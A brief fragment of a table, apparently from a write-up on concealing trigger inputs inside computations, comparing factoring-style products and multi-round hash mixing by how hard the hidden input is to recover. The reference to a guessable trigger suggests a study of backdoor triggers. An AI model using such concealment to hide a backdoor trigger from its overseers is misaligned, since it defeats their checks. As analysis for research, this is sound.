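| Products of unknown inputs | Use mathematics specific to the equation | Very easy for Pell's equation, impractical for factoring large numbers |
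| Hash-like mixing over many rounds | Guess likely inputs | Impractical unless the hash is weak or the trigger is guessable |
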